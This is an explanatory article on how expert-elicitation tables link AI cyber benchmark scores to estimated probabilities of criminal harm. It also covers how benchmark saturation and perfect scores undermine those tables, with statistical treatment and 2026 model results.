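# Harm probabilities tied to AI benchmark scores, and what happens when the benchmarks saturate

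## What is a score-to-harm table and how is one made?

A score-to-harm table lists experts' estimates of how likely some harm is when people with bad intentions can use an AI model that achieves a given test result. Each row pairs a test result with the estimated probability of the harm, or of one step towards it. Analysts build these tables because AI developers regularly publish test results, but hardly anyone has data on the harm that follows.

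The experts who filled in the early tables gave estimates for models far stronger than any that existed, so that the estimates would be ready when such models arrived, which they soon did. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview reported a perfect score on Cybench, the hacking test used in one of the first tables. That model has either reached the table's last row or passed it, and its score can't show which.

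Cybench is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that researchers give to many AI models to compare them. Each entry in the table is a conditional probability, written P(harm | score), which is the chance of harm assuming that a model gets a particular score. Each row is a score level, a benchmark result that the experts had to assume. Risk analysts mostly care about uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success, number of attempts or damage that comes from using an AI model. Uplift is the gap between a row and the same situation without AI. Nobody has records of how often criminals succeed with a weaker model and with a stronger one, so the figures have to come from elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments from experts. Nuclear regulators also use elicitation, because serious reactor accidents are too rare for their probability to be estimated from past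 cases.

### The Cybench pilot

In March 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published a small trial of the idea, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from a scenario in which a crime group sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, gets malware onto its systems, gains administrator rights, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. They broke this scenario into six quantities: the number of such groups, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each of three stages, and the damage from a completed attack. The trial covered one of the six, the probability that the group develops and deploys the malware. The researchers chose that step because writing malware is close to ordinary coding, for which several benchmarks existed.

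The experts had to assume that the phishing had already worked and that the group had full use of the model, either because it had bypassed the model's safeguards or because it had a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. They did not estimate the separate probability that criminals get such access. They were also given a starting estimate that the group succeeds 25% of the time without AI, which professional forecasters had produced for another study.

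Cybench consists of 40 tasks from capture-the-flag contests, in which teams of hackers attack deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden piece of text. Each task has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. Models seldom solve tasks with long solve times while failing those with short ones, so solve time works as a scale of difficulty. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues picked five tasks that involve attack more than defence, relate to malware, and range from easy to hard. The easiest, at 7 minutes, is to analyse a malicious script. The hardest, at 330 minutes, is to get commands past a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious input to a website.

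SaferAI invited twenty specialists from think tanks, universities, laboratories and government bodies. Eleven accepted and nine turned up. They met online for two hours in two groups, and the organisers separated colleagues from the same organisation. They followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a variant of the older Delphi method. Experts answer alone, look at one another's answers, discuss them, and answer again. They use the discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. They don't have to agree, because the organisers combine the final answers mathematically. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half to revise.

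Two people had to leave after the first hour. Seven answered everything, but the organisers dropped two of them for misreading the question. That left seven experts for the two easiest tasks and five for the other three. Their average second-round answers were as follows.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (given to the experts) | – | 25% | 25% | 25% |
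| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues concluded from these answers that early-2025 models raised the group's chance to 30–35%, and that a model at the top of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

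The 58% in the last row is the average of two very different sets of estimates. The three remaining members of Group A gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and both remaining members of Group B gave 38%. Group A thought that many crime groups have limited technical skill, so a model able to solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that a capture-the-flag task is one clean puzzle, whereas real malware development involves many tangled problems at once, so solving single puzzles well helps little. In Group B's estimates, even the hardest task in the set adds only 13 percentage points to the probability. One of its members wrote, on the last task, that the discussion had persuaded them to care less about how hard the puzzle was and more about how closely it resembled a real network. With two or three people in each group, it is hard to know how much of the gap reflects expertise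 rather than who happened to talk to whom. More tasks of the same kind would not close the gap, as the organisers also concluded, because the groups disagree about what such tasks are evidence of.

The ordering of the rows is also somewhat unreliable. *Unbreakable* took the fastest human team about three times as long as *Network Tools*, yet two of the three Group A members who answered both gave *Unbreakable* the lower estimate. One explained that the task was tedious and required less creativity. Some participants also noticed that they were inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. That tendency would make the estimates in the table rise more steeply than the experts' considered views warrant.

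### What the experts had to assume

The question called for an estimate of "the probability of success of the malicious actor in creating malware using the LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots), "assuming that this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve".

The word "hardest" does a lot of work here. It puts a floor under the imagined model, which can solve this task, and also a lid on it, since it can solve nothing harder. Write *T* for the hardest task a model can solve. The row for task *k* then holds

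P(malware succeeds | *T* = task *k*, the group has access to the model).

An analyst can estimate *T* for a model that fails in the middle of the benchmark, then read the corresponding row of the table. If a model solves every task, the analyst knows only that *T* lies at or beyond the end of the benchmark, and the experts gave no probability for that condition. The table ends at *Frog WAF* because the organisers left out four Cybench tasks with longer solve times, three in the five-hour range and one at 24 hours, as less relevant to malware.

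Even for scores below the benchmark's maximum, the experts interpreted the condition differently. Some asked whether the model could solve the task once or every time, and whether it got one attempt or several. They also asked whether the task they were shown represented all tasks with a similar solve time. SaferAI settled some of these questions in December 2025. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) define the hardest solvable task as one that the model solves more than nine times out of ten, as it does easier tasks, while mostly failing at harder ones. They also told experts to infer what else a model of that strength could do, beyond the skills the task requires. The definition requires harder tasks that the model mostly fails, so it does not fit a model with a perfect score.

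### From one step to nine attack models

The December work extended the pilot from a single probability to whole attacks. SaferAI and its collaborators built nine cyber risk models. They range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoices by phishing, through the theft of data and passwords, denial-of-service attacks and ransomware, to state teams that sabotage power grids or spy on weapons makers. In each model the expected yearly damage is a product:

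number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

The probability of success is itself a product, with one factor for each stage the attacker must complete. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do, from first access to final impact. Experts estimate the probability of completing each stage, assuming the attacker has completed the one before. Nearly every factor depends on a benchmark result, so a single risk model contains many score-to-harm tables.

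Filling in the tables is slow, and human experts did it for only one of SaferAI's nine risk models. In that model, a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized firm through a flaw in a public web application, copies the firm's data and encrypts the originals. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The model has ten factors and five score levels for each benchmark, which comes to about fifty judgments per expert in each of two rounds. To reduce the work, the organisers skipped any probability that was already 85% or more without AI. For each judgment, an expert gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and said how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's plain-language account on the forum LessWrong, estimating this scenario cost $10,000 and took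 eight weeks. For the other eight models, SaferAI used language models in place of human experts.

A simulation then combines the factors. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from a distribution fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. Thousands of runs give a spread of possible yearly losses at a chosen score level, which reflects how unsure the experts were and how much they differed. Each run uses only one expert's answers so that a pessimist's high estimates stay together instead of being offset by another expert's low ones.

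SaferAI's models draw on two benchmarks, Cybench and the harder BountyBench. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 real software systems and 40 bug bounties, which are rewards of $10 to $30,485 for reporting security flaws. An AI model has to detect the flaw, exploit it or repair it. SaferAI mostly used Cybench for steps that call for cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve breaking into working systems. BountyBench has no equivalent of Cybench's first solve time, and bounty size turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in several ways, merged the rankings, and compared the result with a human expert's ranking of some of the tasks.

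### Why the benchmarks had to be unsaturated

SaferAI looked at more than twenty cyber benchmarks and kept these two. Murray, Barrett and colleagues had three main requirements: the research community had to accept the benchmark as a sound measure, its tasks had to be relevant to the attack step in question, and the best models still had to score well below the maximum. The last requirement rules out saturated benchmarks, which no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

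They added some conditions to keep the work manageable, which they say later studies could relax. The benchmark had to use a fixed scoring method, with no second AI system as judge, because changing the judge would make old and new scores incomparable. They preferred a small number of substantial, realistic tasks to hundreds of multiple-choice questions, and they needed the tasks to be ordered by difficulty. Most candidate benchmarks failed because they used multiple-choice questions or an AI judge.

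Of these criteria, the requirement for an unsaturated benchmark is the one that lets a table cover future models. Rows that models have already passed describe the present or the past, but rows above the best current model are forecasts. A company or regulator can use them to look up the estimated risk of a new model on the day its scores appear, without calling the experts back. When the pilot took place, government testers in Britain and the United States had found that leading models could reliably solve most Cybench tasks with solve times up to about half an hour. That put those models between the first and second rows, and the other four rows covered models that did not yet exist.

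This headroom was a large part of the case for using benchmarks. Uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without an AI model, come closer to the real question, but they are expensive. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also objected that their results apply to one model and are outdated as soon as developers replace it. Benchmarks are cheap and anyone can run them on a new model. They also stay useful for longer, as was hoped, but only until models reach the top score. In late 2025 the best results SaferAI cited were about 60% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The Cybench headroom was gone within about four months.

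### How the table can break

A table fails most clearly when a model gets a perfect score. The probability in the experts' last row may still hold as a rough minimum, if more capable models never help criminals less. But the table gives the same probability to every model that solves all the tasks, even if one can barely solve the hardest task and another could solve much harder ones.

A table can also fail well below the benchmark's ceiling, when scores rise but the dangerous skill does not. The experts in the pilot imagined a model whose score came from general ability at breaking into systems. A developer can reach the same score by training a model on similar puzzles or on the benchmark's own tasks, and the table then gives that model the estimate meant for a more dangerous one. Group B already saw only a loose link between solving the puzzles and committing the crime. In the comments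 under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a member of the SaferAI team reported that some experts in the later study had found the benchmark task hardly relevant to the attack step they had to estimate, and said that relying on two benchmarks was probably the approach's main limitation.

The table omits other harms entirely. SaferAI chose its scenarios partly because they had happened often before. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the set towards familiar crimes, and that it might miss experts' example of an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of worm. They thought the bias was defensible over twelve months because they expected new kinds of attack to make up a small part of the risk in that time. Some steps within the familiar crimes, such as deceiving employees, also had no suitable benchmark, so the experts had to judge them from hacking scores.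 Analysts who build networks of this kind normally include a "leak" term, a small probability that the outcome happens by a route the model leaves out. SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity.

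## When is a benchmark saturated?

A perfect score is the clearest sign of saturation, but a benchmark can stop distinguishing between the strongest models well before any of them solves every task. Anyone maintaining a table that maps scores to harm probabilities therefore needs to know the highest score a model can actually achieve and how large a difference between two scores must be to be meaningful.

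### A definition and an index

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are close to its ceiling and chance could explain the differences among their scores. They infer the ceiling from the scores that models have reached. If the top models are level with one another but well short of the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may still score higher. Future models can therefore still reach new rows of a score-to-harm table if the benchmark has stagnated, but not if it is saturated.

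Human performance plays no part in the definition, because models that all beat humans can still differ a lot from each other.

To measure saturation, the researchers take the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and compare the gap between them with the noise to expect from a test of *n* tasks:

noise = √[ (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n* ]

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / noise

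saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index runs from 0, when the gap is many times larger than the noise, to 1, when there is no gap. If the best model averages 99% on a 40-task benchmark and the fifth best averages 97%, the noise is about 8 percentage points, *R* is 0.25 and the index is 0.94. With 4,000 tasks, the same two scores would give an index of 0.52.

Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n*, whereas the ordinary formula for sampling error divides by *n*. They chose the square root because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with *n* the largest would hardly ever have counted as saturated.

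Of 60 widely used text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more on the index, which the paper classes as high saturation, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of tasks. About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 55% of those over five years old, though that trend is not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice questions.

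The finding about the number of tasks follows partly from the formula, which includes *n*. The count of 29 also depends on the formula's use of the square root of *n*. When the researchers used plain *n* instead, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation class, out of the study's five. A bigger problem for anyone with a harm table is that the index uses the best score so far as the ceiling. The top model is then at the ceiling by definition, so the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Telling them apart requires examining the tasks the models fail.

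### Ceilings below 100%

If 5% of a benchmark's tasks contain a mistake that makes them impossible, the real ceiling is 95%, and a model that scores higher has probably learned the mistakes. Such tasks are common enough to matter. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, many of the tasks that models often fail have automatic checks that reject working solutions.

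The cybersecurity benchmark *CyberGym* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a harder case because nobody knows the highest achievable score. It contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. In the usual version, a model gets the source code and a description of a flaw that developers have already fixed, and has to write an input that triggers it. The best systems scored about 20% at launch. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.1% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview. That 0.7-point gap is smaller than the sampling error on the difference between two such scores, which is about 1.4 points, so the two models are effectively level.

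*Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by depthfirst, reports that several companies now claim scores above 90%. If those claims are right, the Mythos models stagnated below the benchmark's ceiling, at about 84%. That score had looked like the ceiling, and Mythos 5's crash rate seemed to support this. It crashed the target program in 99.4% of the tasks, so nearly all its misses were crashes that didn't count as the listed flaw.

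The highest achievable score is probably still below 100%. depthfirst, a security company that has built a similar test for its own use, found that some failures came from limits of the test software, crash reports that did not match the expected one, and descriptions that conflicted with the recorded fix. The company thinks the difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark. *CyberGym Benchmark*, a reference page on the test, gives a second-hand account of Microsoft's analysis of its own failures when its system scored 88.45%. In 82% of the cases where the system searched the wrong part of the code, the description was vague and named no function or file. A better system might solve some of those tasks anyway, so they do not establish the highest achievable score either.

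CyberGym also shows that saturation depends on which models are being compared. Anthropic reported 52.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6 and 78.1% for Opus 4.8. The benchmark separates these models easily, even though it can't separate the two Mythos models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) concludes for this reason that no fixed score marks saturation.

### Why 40 tasks are too few

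Even if every task were flawless, a small benchmark would be poor at distinguishing between models that score near the top. A model with a true success rate of 97% fails three times as often as one with a rate of 99%, which could matter a great deal in a long attack where every step has to work. But if both models try each of Cybench's 40 tasks once, the weaker one will fail 1.2 tasks on average and the stronger one 0.4.

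The weaker model has a 30% chance of a perfect score (0.97⁴⁰), and the stronger has a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰). The stronger model scores higher only 57% of the time. They tie 31% of the time, and the weaker one scores higher the other 12%. The test would need about 760 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Running each task ten times gives a better estimate of how reliably a model solves those 40 tasks, but it doesn't add harder tasks or new kinds of problems.

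### Cybench from 17.5% to 100%

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) introduced the benchmark and tested eight models on its 40 tasks, allowing one attempt per task and 15 steps per attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks, with seven. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The researchers intended the benchmark "to remain relevant for years to come", but Anthropic declared it saturated 18 months later, in February 2026.

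| Model | Reported | Tasks | Attempts per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | August 2024 | 40 | 1 | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37 | 30 | 93% of attempts; every task solved at least once |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after corrections | April 2026 | 35 | 30 | 100% of attempts, rounded |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 35 | 10 | 100% of attempts |

The rows are not fully comparable because they define success differently. Anthropic's February system card reports that Opus 4.6 succeeds on 93% of attempts on average, and on 100% of tasks if a task counts as solved when any of 30 attempts succeeds. The second measure is very lenient, since a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would have a 96% chance of solving a task at least once in 30 attempts. SaferAI's later definition of a solvable task, which requires more than nine successes in ten, is much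 closer to the first measure.

In April, Anthropic disclosed that its grading had marked some correct submissions as wrong. In the corrected chart, Opus 4.6 scores 100% per attempt, and Opus 4.5 rises from 79% to 89%. Anthropic had also cut the number of tasks from 37 to 35, citing infrastructure limits. Dropping those two tasks would explain less than half of Opus 4.5's rise even if it had failed both every time, so the rest must come from the grading or from other changes in how Anthropic ran the test. The February card also gave 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about the same as the best Cybench score SaferAI cited in late 2025. If the errors affected that figure too, anyone who used it to look up a harm probability used the row for a score that was too low.

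Mythos Preview's result is much cleaner. It succeeded in all 350 attempts, though these covered 35 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic said that Cybench was no longer informative about its strongest models, and had stopped running the benchmark by June. A newer model may therefore have no Cybench score to look up in the table.

### The UK's own tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute grades its capture-the-flag tasks from beginner to expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, the Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level. At apprentice level, two grades lower, the model completed more than 85%, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* One likely reason the two figures are so close is that the Institute let models use up to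 50 million tokens, the word fragments they read and write, on an expert task but only 2.5 million on an apprentice one.

The Institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to link many steps into one attack. *The Last Ones* has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and the Institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish *Cooling Tower*, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

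About a month later, in May, the Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished *The Last Ones* in six of ten attempts and *Cooling Tower* in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on *The Last Ones* is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Completing *Cooling Tower* is stronger evidence, because no model had done it before.

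The Institute had warned that ranges without defences would soon fail to separate the best models. It added *Doing Life*, a 23-step range with antivirus software on every machine and some protection against tampering with network traffic, but no active defenders. In the results Anthropic published in June, no model had finished it, although the best attempts reached step 21. Mythos 5 reached that step more consistently than any other model, while Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. Mythos 5 also matched the six out of ten on *The Last Ones* but failed to finish *Cooling Tower*, so the newer model was not ahead on every range.

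### The successors in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, developers and testing companies were replacing their cyber benchmarks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) listed new ones from Irregular, Wiz and Vals AI, and quoted a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last years were saturating in months. In July, Anthropic reported five cyber evaluations for Claude Opus 5, none of which was Cybench or CyberGym. Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, that it had retired CyberGym because the benchmark was saturated.

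One of the replacements was already close to its maximum. In the Firefox 147 test, a model gets crashes found in an old version of the browser and must turn them into a working attack on its JavaScript engine. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 70.8% and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250, or 98%, five months after Anthropic first reported results on the test. The 250 attempts are also less varied than a reader might expect from their number. Anthropic found that nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs.

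ExploitBench is further from saturation. It scores attacks on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine by how many of 16 achievements the model reaches, up to running any code the attacker chooses. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 achievements in a single uninterrupted attempt, up from 10.4 for Mythos 5. Including a second set of runs, in which the test software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early, Mythos 5.1 gained full control in 222 of 410 runs, compared with 132 for Mythos 5 and two for Opus 4.8. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* noted that the test also separates Mythos Preview from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the two had looked level on several older benchmarks.

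Models' scores on a third test, which Anthropic built from about 830 entry points into open-source software, are level on one measure but differ on another. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all found a memory-related crash in 79% to 80% of the targets. It is unclear from the scores whether the remaining fifth are impossible to crash or just too hard for these models. The test would look stagnated from the crash rate alone, but Mythos 5.1 fully took over the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5.

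ExploitGym, with 869 real flaws, is the largest of the new tests, and Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 on it too. To succeed, a model has to capture a secret by running unauthorised code, and an AI judge then checks whether it used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model that took the test. SaferAI's rule against AI judges would have excluded ExploitGym from its tables, regardless of how much room models have left to improve on it.

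## What harm probability goes with a perfect score?

Analysts can't get a harm probability from a new benchmark until experts have filled in a table for it. In the meantime, they may still use the pilot's Cybench table, even for a model that solves every task, and would naturally take the 58% from its last row. The experts gave that estimate for a model whose hardest solvable task was *Frog WAF*, but a model with a perfect score may be able to solve much harder tasks.

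The same kind of mismatch causes little error in the middle of the table. If the hardest task a model can solve took the fastest human team three hours, the model falls between *Unbreakable*, at 123 minutes, and *Just Another Pickle Jail*, at 244, so its probability should lie between the 35% and 48% in those rows. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) rounded down in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the report on SaferAI's nine cyber risk models. They judged that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve Cybench tasks of up to about 45 minutes, so they used the nearest lower row in their human experts' table, an 11-minute task. Their estimate was probably too low, but the next row up limits the error, whereas a model with a perfect score has no higher row to limit it.

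### Censored scores

Statisticians call a perfect score censored because it shows only that the true value is at or beyond the end of the scale.

The standard treatment in economics of scales that stop at a limit began with Tobin (1958). In *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables*, Tobin studied household spending on durable goods, such as cars. Spending can't fall below zero, so a family that nearly bought a car and one that never considered it are both recorded as zero. Tobin's model separates the recorded figure from an underlying inclination to spend, which can take any value. Economists now call it the Tobit model, a name that Amemiya traces to its similarity to probit, an older method.

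A benchmark's limit is at the top. Write θ for a model's latent capability, the unobserved skill level behind its scores, and *c* for the level needed to solve the hardest task. Assume for now that the table's last row is that task. Then

recorded level = θ if θ is below *c*

recorded level = *c* if θ is at or above *c*.

To fit a model of this kind, the analyst uses the exact value of each uncensored score and, for each censored one, only the probability of landing at or above the limit, *c*. This avoids assuming that every perfect scorer has a capability of exactly *c*. But the scores contain no information about how capabilities are spread above *c*. Tobin's approach fills the gap by assuming that the whole distribution is normal, so the part below *c* determines the part above it. With AI models, the analyst would be estimating how capable the best models are from the imperfect scores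 of weaker ones.

Greene's *Censored Data and Truncated Distributions* treats censoring as a practical problem of data collection. This fits Cybench, whose creators had to stop adding tasks somewhere. Strong models began to drop out of the data altogether once Anthropic stopped running the benchmark. Econometricians call this truncation, and it is worse than censoring because a censored score at least shows that a strong model exists. The textbook chapter *Limited Dependent Variables* gives the example of a study of incomes that includes only people above, or only people below, a poverty line.

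### Averaging over the levels above the ceiling

Let *h*(θ) be the probability of harm when criminals have a model of capability θ. The table's last row holds *h*(*c*). The probability that goes with a perfect score is

P(harm | perfect score) = ∫ *h*(θ) *f*(θ | θ ≥ *c*) dθ, integrating from *c* upwards.

Here *f*(θ | θ ≥ *c*) describes how probable each capability level is for a model that has reached the ceiling. The result is the average harm probability across all levels from the ceiling up, weighted by the chance that the model is at each level.

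The formula simplifies by assuming that the score is related to harm only through capability, and that every model with a perfect score is at or above *c*. A slightly weaker model can get a perfect score by luck if it tries each task only once, which would pull the average down. Repeated attempts at each task, like those Mythos Preview made, largely rule this out.

If harm never becomes less likely as capability rises, every *h*(θ) in the average is at least *h*(*c*), so the average is too, and the last row is a lower bound. It equals the right answer only if no perfect scorer is stronger than *c*, or if capability above *c* doesn't help criminals any further.

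The condition about harm is plausible but not certain. Murray and colleagues report that in SaferAI's ransomware study, the human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with capability. Language models stood in for experts in the other scenarios, and their estimates did not rise steadily. In two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large firms, they put the risk with late-2025 AI below the risk with no AI. The stated reason was that AI tools of that strength would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the models' ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's and to leave out its high values, so part of the drop may come from how they expressed uncertainty. SaferAI also held defences fixed. Defenders get stronger models too, so actual harm could fall as capability rises, even if each attacker would do better against an unchanged target. The lower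 bound therefore applies only if defences are as the experts imagined them.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how far the average can move. Measure capability by the length of the longest task a model can solve, and count the doublings beyond the last row. Let the harm probability be 0.50 at the ceiling and rise by 0.07 with each further doubling until it reaches 1, which takes about 7.1 doublings. Let the excess follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, so that most perfect scorers are a little past the ceiling and a few are far past it. The average is then

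0.50 + 0.07 *m* (1 − e^(−7.14/*m*)).

| Mean excess above the ceiling | Harm probability for a perfect score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 1 doubling | 0.57 |
| 2 doublings | 0.64 |
| 3 doublings | 0.69 |
| 5 doublings | 0.77 |

The 0.07 is close to what the pilot's experts implied. The 330-minute task is about 5.6 doublings longer than the 7-minute one. Over that range, the average estimate rose by 5 to 6 percentage points per doubling, with Group A's rising by about 8 and Group B's by about 2.

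The choice of group matters more than the choice of mean. If the average excess is three doublings and each group's slope continues past the last row, Group A's estimate rises from 72% to 89% and Group B's from 38% to 44%. The gap grows from 34 points to 45. If Group B is right that solving puzzles has little to do with writing malware, the censoring hardly matters, because extra puzzle-solving ability doesn't help criminals much.

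### Why the answer changes while the score stays the same

In the example, a perfect score goes with a harm probability of 0.57 or 0.69, depending on which models earned it, even though the harm curve is the same. The first models to solve a whole benchmark are probably just capable enough to do it. Later models get the same score with capability to spare, so the average harm probability rises. This average can't fall if newer perfect scorers are at least as likely as older ones to exceed any given level of capability, and the probability of harm never decreases as capability increases.

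Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both already score 100% on Cybench in Anthropic's corrected results, although Mythos Preview got clearly further in the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network.

The upward drift applies to the strongest models, so the estimate should not rise over time for every perfect scorer. A small, cheap model that solves all of Cybench in 2027 may have only just reached the ceiling, as the leading models had a year or so earlier. If many such models catch up, the average harm probability among perfect scorers could fall while the most capable model becomes more dangerous. The analyst therefore has to decide which group of models the new one resembles, using its developer, its size, or other evidence of how far its ability might exceed what the benchmark can measure.

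### What SaferAI estimated at saturation

Murray and colleagues calculated the risk in each of their nine scenarios for the best AI of late 2025 and for a model that saturates both Cybench and BountyBench. In seven scenarios, the late-2025 models already raised the expected yearly damage above the level without AI. The estimates were higher still at saturation.

SaferAI's saturated setting for Cybench corresponds to *Randsubware*, which is 38th on a list of 42 tasks ordered from easiest to hardest. The list includes two tasks from the benchmark's public code that the original paper left out. For BountyBench, the saturated setting corresponds to the hardest task in SaferAI's own ranking.

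The report gives detailed figures from the simulated experts for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The first four rows below show the most likely value of each quantity.

| | Best AI of late 2025 | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 | 250 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Total yearly damage | $103 million | $196 million |
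| Range of total damage (5th to 95th percentile) | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

Human experts expected much larger increases in the same scenario, some more than ten times as large. The gap between human and simulated experts widened as the tasks got harder. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues connect this gap to the reasons the two groups gave. The simulated experts doubted that a model would be very useful to criminals just because it had saturated Cybench, which contains only capture-the-flag puzzles. Group B made a similar argument in the pilot. Simulated experts supplied all the estimates for the other eight scenarios, so if the human experts are right, the figures for saturated benchmarks in those scenarios are probably too low.

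The human experts also became less certain as capability rose, and they put more probability on extreme values. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the experts having seen what existing models could do, while nobody had yet observed a model at the saturated level. The simulated experts showed no such clear pattern. In the table above, the top of their range is about 200 times the bottom for late-2025 AI and about 96 times at saturation.

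As tasks got harder, the human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Their disagreement about probabilities did not grow, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 1. For a perfect score, this limit means that a probability of 58% in the last row can be at most 42 percentage points too low. The number of attackers has no such limit, so a lower bound on yearly damage doesn't show how high the damage could be. Murray and colleagues add that their method probably understates rare, very costly attacks, because experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average.

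The experts' reasons also suggest that harm may rise in steps. For attacks on large power companies, the simulated experts thought that late-2025 AI could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, and that a model able to saturate the benchmarks probably could. The human experts' estimates for breaking into a firm's network stayed flat over the easier tasks, jumped, and then levelled off. A smooth curve like the one in the worked example would miss any further jump just above the hardest task.

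### "Exactly this hard" or "at least this hard"?

All of this assumes the experts pictured a model exactly at the top level. If they pictured one at or above it, the last row already includes some allowance for capability above that level, and adding more would double-count it.

The definition given to the human experts suggests "exactly", since the imagined model mostly fails at anything harder than the stated task. But the methodology paper isn't consistent, because Murray and colleagues illustrate the finished mapping with a question about a model that "could perform all tasks up to task X", which leaves open what it can do beyond X. The simulated experts got similar wording. If this looser wording had any effect, it should have raised their estimates, but their estimates were lower than the human experts', so the wording can't explain the gap.

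The pilot's experts seem to have read the lower rows as "exactly". They put the malware group's chance at 28% for a model able to solve the 7-minute task, only three points above the figure without AI. If they had averaged over every model that can solve at least that task, including very strong ones, their estimate should have been well above 28%. One expert, whose comments Murray and colleagues published with the raw estimates, reasoned that existing models could probably already solve harder tasks, so a large effect at this level would perhaps have been visible in the real world. That argument makes sense only for a model that can't do much more than the task in question.

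The top row can't be checked this way, because there is no harder row to compare it with. An expert who read it as "at least" had to guess how far past the ceiling such models would be, and their answer includes that guess. In the worked example, two experts who agreed completely about the harm curve could have answered 57% and 69% only because they disagreed about future AI models. The organisers would have mistaken this for a disagreement about crime. The experts also made these guesses in 2025, before any model had a perfect score.

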